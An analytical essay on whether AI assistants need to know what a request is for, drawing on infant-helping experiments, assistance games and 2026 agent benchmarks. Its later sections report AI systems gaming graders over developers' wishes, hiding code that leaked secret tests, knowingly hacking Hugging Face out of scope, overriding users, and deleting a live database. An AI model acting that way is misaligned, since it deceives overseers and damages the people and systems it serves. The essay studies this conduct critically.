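One way to test whether a model relies on more than word association is to invent an object. Suppose Mira made a dax for catching rain, and Tom traps beetles in it. In a second version of the story, Tom made the dax for trapping beetles, and Mira catches rain in it. The two versions share nearly all their words, so a rule based only on which words occur together would give the same answer to "What was it made for?" both times. A model could still pass by following the grammar. Asking whether a pinhole in the bottom would make the dax useless for its maker's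 purpose would be more informative, because the story doesn't mention holes and the answer depends on whether the maker wanted to catch water or beetles.

Some results count against the idea that models rely on the simplest kind of association. GPT-4o chose a swimming cap for carrying water, although people seldom write about using swimming caps that way. When a speaker asked for "the largest block", GPT-6 Astra almost never chose one hidden from that speaker, though the words alone didn't rule it out.

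Other results suggest that models often answer without working out how anyone would use the object. GPT-5 usually failed to reject broken tools, and an untrained Qwen model chose a pen's rubber grip for trimming wrapping paper. Poor vision may explain some of these mistakes. But a model that represents why a tool suits a job should usually detect when one doesn't, and these models didn't do so reliably.

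These tests recorded only the models' answers. To check whether a model represents an object's purpose internally, researchers could train a small program to identify the maker's purpose from the model's internal activity, then test the program on stories about new objects. Success would show that the information was there, but not that the model used it. Brain scans of people watching someone grasp a bottle have the same limitation.

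The researchers would therefore also have to change the model's internal activity. They could give a model the story in which Mira made the dax to catch rain, then alter the activity that seemed to represent her purpose so that it matched trapping beetles. If the model then answered that the dax was for beetles but still answered that a pinhole would ruin it, they would probably have changed only a link between words. If it also stopped answering that a pinhole would ruin the dax and began to recommend a lid, that would be good evidence that it had been using a representation of what the dax was for.

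## Whether a helper must know what a request is for

The example of the man who walks into the doors of a closed cabinet comes from an experiment, in which he was carrying magazines. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) put 24 toddlers aged 18 months in ten situations where a man they had just met was having trouble. For example, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, or he lost a spoon through a hole in a box and didn't know the box had a flap in its side. He never asked for help, and the toddlers got no reward or praise for giving it.

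Each situation had a control version with similar events but no problem to solve. In the cabinet control, the man bumped into the doors while trying to lift the magazines on top of the cabinet, so opening the doors would not have helped him. In the marker control, he threw the marker on the floor on purpose. Every toddler saw five situations with a problem and five without.

In six of the ten situations, including the cabinet, the toddlers did the helpful thing more often when the man had a problem than when he didn't. He bumped into the cabinet doors in both versions, so a toddler who just liked opening cabinets should have opened this one equally often in each. All but two of the toddlers helped at least once. They took about five seconds on average to help, and 84 per cent of the helpful acts came before the man had looked at the child.

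Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three young chimpanzees raised by people. The chimpanzees fetched an object 5, 9 and 10 times out of 13 when a familiar caretaker was reaching for it, and 0, 0 and 3 times when she didn't need it. They did not reliably help with any other kind of problem, even in two extra tasks that made the problem more obvious. Perhaps they couldn't tell what she wanted in those tasks, since an outstretched arm is easier to interpret than a bump against a door. They may also have lacked the motive to help. But *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) reports that other chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, whether or not they got a reward. That makes a lack of motive less likely.

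The toddlers could go only by what the man seemed to be trying to do. A helper who receives a request also has its words, and might be able to follow them without knowing what the request is for.

### What a request leaves out

Suppose a woman asks a household robot to clear her desk. The robot could do so by sweeping everything onto the floor. She didn't say that she wanted to keep her notes, that the mug of pencils shouldn't go in the dishwasher, or that the books shouldn't block the door. She couldn't have listed every such condition, and she wouldn't have thought of most of them. A robot that knew only her words could therefore clear the desk in a way that defeated her purpose. It could infer many of the conditions if it knew that she wanted room to work.

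This is a good argument, but a helper can be useful without knowing what a request is for. A thermostat contains no information about comfort, yet it keeps people comfortable by comparing the temperature with a number and turning the heating on or off. A pharmacy assistant can fill a prescription exactly as written without knowing what the medicine treats, and might do harm by guessing. In both cases somebody else knew the purpose and turned it into a rule. The rule works until something happens that its author didn't foresee, such as a window being left open all winter.

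A helper can also ask or offer options. If the robot doesn't know whether the woman wants her notes, it can ask before touching them. A shop assistant can lay out five scarves and let the customer choose. The helper still has to know something, though less than before. The robot has to realise that the notes are worth asking about and the sweet wrappers aren't, and the shop assistant has to know roughly what the scarf is for, such as a funeral, to pick five suitable ones.

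A helper therefore must know what a request is for when many actions would fit the words but only some would serve the person, and the helper has to choose without a complete rule or a chance to check. An example is clearing someone's desk with nobody there to ask. The helper doesn't need to know the purpose to heat a room to 20 degrees, or to do a task whose result the person can easily inspect and undo. Even when the purpose matters, a helper rarely needs the whole chain of purposes; the toddlers opened the cabinet without knowing why anybody would want magazines in it.

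### Assistance games

In 2016 the computer scientists Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a mathematical model of a helper that doesn't know what the person wants. In this model, called an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same surroundings and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goal, θ (theta). The person knows θ, but the machine starts with only a prior probability for each possible goal.

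The machine watches what the person does or says, and uses inverse planning to update these probabilities. It can then work out the expected reward of each thing it might do:

expected reward of an action = the sum, over all possible goals, of P(θ | behaviour so far) × reward(action, θ)

Asking a question is also an action. It moves no objects, but the answer changes the robot's probabilities and may lead to a better action afterwards. Correction is useful for the same reason. If the woman grabs the robot's arm as it reaches for her notes, the robot learns something about θ, and if it maximises expected reward, it should usually stop. The woman also benefits from making her goal clear, so she might tidy one corner of the desk as a demonstration.

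Behaviour is incomplete evidence of what people want, and an assistance game doesn't make goals any easier to infer from it, as Großmann notes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). A machine that initially assigns the true goal zero probability will never find it. The model also assumes that the machine gets its reward from satisfying the person. Engineers can write that into a game much more easily than into a trained network.

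### Acting or asking

The model does make it possible to calculate when a question is worthwhile. Suppose the robot finds handwritten notes on the desk and has to decide whether to file them or throw them away. A right guess is worth 10, a wrong guess is worth −20 because the notes are gone, and a question costs 1 because it interrupts the woman. If the robot gives probability p to its best guess, the expected values are:

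acting: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

asking: 10 − 1 = 9

Acting is better only if 30p − 20 is more than 9, so p has to be above 29/30, or about 97 per cent. Now suppose the robot is deciding where to put the mug. If it guesses wrong, the woman has to fetch the mug from the kitchen, which costs 2. Acting is then worth 12p − 2, and it beats asking only when p is above 11/12, or about 92 per cent. In general, the robot should act without asking only if:

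p > 1 − (cost of a question) / (value of a right guess + cost of a wrong one)

A wrong guess about the notes is ten times as bad as one about the mug, but the threshold is only five percentage points higher. Both thresholds are high because asking carries only a small penalty. If the woman is in a meeting and the penalty for asking is 5, the thresholds fall to 83 per cent for the notes and 58 per cent for the mug. If the robot can't ask, it should leave the notes alone unless it is at least 67 per cent sure, but 17 per cent is enough for the mug.

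These figures assume that the woman's answer removes all doubt and that the robot's confidence is accurate. If the robot is right only half the time when it reports 97 per cent confidence, it will throw away many notes by mistake.

### How often assistants ask

Several studies from 2026 tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, on requests with something missing. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting the access permissions on a folder. They wrote one complete version of each request, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models tried every version in four harnesses, which are the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. To succeed, an agent had to finish the original task without breaking any of its original rules.

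*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code project. It varied how clearly each instruction described the action, how precisely it identified the object, and how much damage a mistake could do. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) kept 74 web tasks the same and varied who was asking. A language model played the users, who included retired people and busy managers. It rewrote each request as that user would phrase it and answered the agent's questions.

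| Study | How often agents asked | Result when the request was clear | Result when it wasn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | 9–11% of unclear requests in three harnesses, 27% in the fourth | 76.5% success | 0–34% success, depending on what was unclear |
| Ji and colleagues | 2–45% of all runs, depending on the agent | 68% safe success when the agent acted | 9% when several objects fitted the instruction |
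| Li and colleagues | 609 questions in 3,330 runs | 69% of requirements met | 44% when a simulated user rephrased the request |

The 9 per cent figure most directly measures how often agents guess right. When an instruction said only something like "the old one" and several objects fitted, the agents still acted in 36 to 81 per cent of runs, usually on the wrong object. The study included smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger ones may guess better, but they would have to improve a great deal to reach even the lower threshold for the mug.

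Ji and colleagues also criticise the agents for ignoring danger. The agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would do little harm, and in 64 per cent when it would affect a shared or live system. But when asking the user takes little effort, how sure an agent should be before acting hardly depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The more serious fault is therefore that the agents acted in either case when they had so little idea which object the user meant.

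Whether an agent asks for clarification depends partly on its harness. One small OpenAI model asked in 32 per cent of runs in the company's own harness but only 10.5 per cent in another. Agents asked more often as the object of a request became less clear, but not consistently more often as the intended action became less clear. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent has an obvious question to ask when there are four possible branches, but no clear place to begin when the aim is vague.

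In Huang and colleagues' worst result, agents given requests that left out the constraints finished the task 77.5 per cent of the time, but none of those runs counted as a success because every one had broken a rule. The agents couldn't have learned those rules from the request. One missing rule, for example, banned access to certain material, and a human contractor who hadn't heard of the ban might have broken it too. The result shows how much damage an omission can do, but it is weak evidence of how well the models infer purposes.

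Nobody answered the agents' questions in that study, so Huang and colleagues estimated how often the agents would have succeeded if every question had led to the complete request. Success would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing. It would have risen only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when the constraints were missing, since an agent has no reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists.

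### Questions that don't help

Asking more questions is not enough, because an agent can ask the wrong ones. In Li and colleagues' study, only 24 per cent of questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the rephrased requests went from 43 to 42 per cent. On original requests that called for an action, such as sending an email, asking first lowered its score from 58 to 47 per cent, because the simulated user replied with conditions that weren't in the original task.

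This changes the calculation for the notes and the mug. If only one question in four gets the robot the information it needs, a question is worth asking only if it would still be worth asking at four times the trouble. The thresholds then drop from 97 to 87 per cent for the notes and from 92 to 67 per cent for the mug. An agent that asks bad questions therefore has some reason to ask few of them, but this does not excuse an accuracy of 9 per cent.

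In Li and colleagues' study, too, the main problem was carrying out the request rather than understanding what the user wanted. They looked at cases where an agent did worse on a rephrased request than on the original. In 60 per cent of these, the agent had tried to meet a requirement that the user had mentioned and got it wrong. In 17 per cent, it lost points solely for things the user had never said.

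Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, have a similar weakness. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 176 cases in which a researcher asked an agent a question, read the answer and asked again with more detail. The first question most often left out a technical term or the scope, such as a period or a place. Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests and gave the resulting questions to three agents.

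Most of the time the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. Their answers met fewer of the original requirements, but their citations supported their claims as well as before. The user would therefore get a well-sourced report on a slightly different question, which may be harder to detect than an obvious mistake.

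Training can improve both a model's decision to ask and its choice of question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models merely told to ask when necessary either asked every time or asked questions too vague to help. The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 86 per cent of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in 84 per cent of cases overall. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer did as well as GPT-5 on programming tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Extra questions often made no difference to the result or made it worse. The low rates in the table probably reflect how developers have trained these agents more than any fixed limit on what models can learn.

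### What the companies tell their models to do

Two of the largest AI companies have published rules on how far their models should look beyond a user's words. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its Claude models to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. The models should consider the goals and unstated standards behind a request, as well as the person's long-term wellbeing, while respecting people's right to decide their own affairs. If Claude can't see how to do a task as specified, it may say so, which Anthropic considers much better than bypassing a safeguard.

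OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, similarly tells models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. If a request is still unclear, a model should usually attempt it, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate, weighing the harm from a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, as in the calculation about the notes. A model that is fixing one bug should also mention any others it notices, but needn't fix them.

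The companies differ more over what a model may do with a purpose it has inferred. OpenAI allows its models to pursue only goals that follow from their instructions and the Model Spec, so an inferred purpose mainly helps them interpret what a user asked for. Anthropic gives a larger role to Claude's own judgement about what would be good for the user. The two approaches would probably lead to the same response in the case of the desk, but they might lead to different ones if a user asked for help with a plan that seemed likely to make her unhappy.

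OpenAI's preference for attempting the task and stating assumptions suits short answers, which a user can read and correct in seconds, better than it suits long tasks. In Wen and colleagues' study, agents that stated an assumption lost more marks in three of the four conditions than agents that didn't notice that anything was missing. The assumptions probably didn't cause this, because agents are more likely to notice large gaps. But stating an assumption clearly didn't make up for the missing information, and the user learned of the assumption only after the agent had written the whole report.

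### Knowing the purpose and doing something else

Helping takes both a grasp of the other person's goal and a motive to help, as Warneken and Tomasello point out. A swindler who wants a widow's savings has to understand what she hopes to do with the money, and may understand it better than her children do, but he has no motive to help her. Even a perfect understanding of what people want would therefore not be enough to make a machine helpful.

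Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether training can give a model the first without the second. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In such a run, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what they want behaves just like one that does whatever the grader rewards.

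The researchers therefore created a conflict by training one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a grader that rewards finishing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. For a second copy, the documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then worked on a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

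| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the late version mostly did the opposite of what it had learned OpenAI's leadership wanted. Its written reasoning often made the choice explicit, so it had not simply overlooked the promise. In another example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, a late version was asked for an odd number but also shown a note indicating that the grader rewarded even ones. It gave an even number to satisfy the grader.

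These were unfinished versions of one model, and the researchers had planted the relevant beliefs, so the percentages don't measure how often o3 or newer products behave this way. But they show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what the grader rewards than to what its developers want. In an assistance game, what is rewarded can't differ from what the person wants, because the machine and the person share the same reward. In real training, the reward is a score, which a model can raise without serving the purpose the score was meant to track.

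Finished models sometimes do this too. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. Großmann describes METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but it continued, noting that the task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same. This differs from the case of the vision-language models that could say which blocks another person saw but still moved the wrong one. Those models seem to have failed to connect two facts, whereas the agent had recognised that its own action was out of scope.

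### Were the early fears wrong?

Early writers on AI safety worried that machines would fail to understand what people meant. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2016 example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones. Researchers expected to have to specify the robot's reward in advance. It is easy to write a reward for an empty floor, but very hard to write one for cleaning a room the way a sensible person would.

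Leibo and colleagues argue that language models have largely removed this difficulty, because a model can already infer that somebody probably wants the phone, and a user can just tell it to behave as a human cleaner would. They expect such systems to fail by departing from their assigned role, as when a user tricks them into breaking their rules, rather than by ignoring side effects.

They are right about the wrapper and the phone. Current models have learned a lot about what people normally want, and it would now be surprising if a robot swept everything off the desk because nobody had forbidden it. The results on vague instructions don't contradict this, because an agent can't use common sense to work out which of four old branches the user meant.

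Leibo and colleagues' argument is weaker about how models will behave than about what they know. They based it on the fact that the most powerful systems of 2024 had learned by imitating human language rather than through reinforcement learning, which they thought more likely to produce alien goals. Companies have since used far more reinforcement learning, and o3 became more inclined to side with its grader during this kind of training. The early fear that machines wouldn't understand people's purposes now looks exaggerated, but it still seems reasonable to fear that they might understand those purposes and pursue something else.

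Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between harm caused by incompetent AI systems and harm caused by competent but misdirected ones. An improvement that reduces the first kind of harm can increase the second. Better recognition of purposes seems to be such an improvement, because it would help an honest robot keep the right notes but would also help a model that optimized only for its score work out what would satisfy the person checking it.

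### Guessing too much

A well-meaning helper can also go wrong by trusting its guess about a purpose more than the person's own words. Suppose the woman tells the robot to leave the mug of pencils on her desk. The robot knows that mugs are for drinking and that she likes a tidy room, so it tips out the pencils and takes the mug to the kitchen. It is right about what mugs are for, but she had every right to use hers differently, and it overrode her.

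Li and colleagues' simulated users often asked an agent to prepare something and then stop, for instance to draft a job offer so they could check it before it was sent. The automatic scoring counted these stops as failures, because the original task was to send the offer. In one such case, the scoring recorded a failure, but the user rated the agent five out of five. An agent that ignored the request to stop because the user obviously wanted to hire somebody would have scored higher. Training agents on scores like these would teach them to override people.

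More information about a person doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a profile of each user that included age and education, its average score on information-finding tasks fell by about three percentage points. It fell by seven points for the older users, who also got shorter answers. The model may have treated older age as a sign that a person wanted less detail, but the researchers didn't establish why the scores fell.

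Agents also do more than they are asked to. In Ji and colleagues' study, even when the instruction named the exact object, agents went beyond what the job required in 31 per cent of the runs in which they acted. When the object was unclear, the figure was 87 per cent. In the study's records, agents inferred a plausible object from what was around them and acted on it without checking, though some of the overreach is probably carelessness. Ji and colleagues mention a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which supplies software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent was reportedly working on a test version of the system when it deleted the company's live database and its backups.

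Großmann explains why overriding people is so easy to excuse. An "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that the person would have endorsed. A helper that has ignored an instruction can nearly always find a broader goal that its action served. The person, in turn, can call any bad result unintended. Großmann proposes specifying the intention before anyone knows the outcome. A robot could do this by telling the woman what it thinks she wants before it moves anything, which takes no more effort than asking a question.

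An inferred purpose is therefore a good reason to fill gaps in a request, or to speak up when the request seems likely to defeat its own point, but not to do what the person has ruled out, except perhaps in an emergency. OpenAI's rule about bugs applies this distinction to programming by having the model mention the other bugs and let the programmer decide. If the kitchen has run out of mugs, the robot can tell the woman, but it should leave the pencils where they are.
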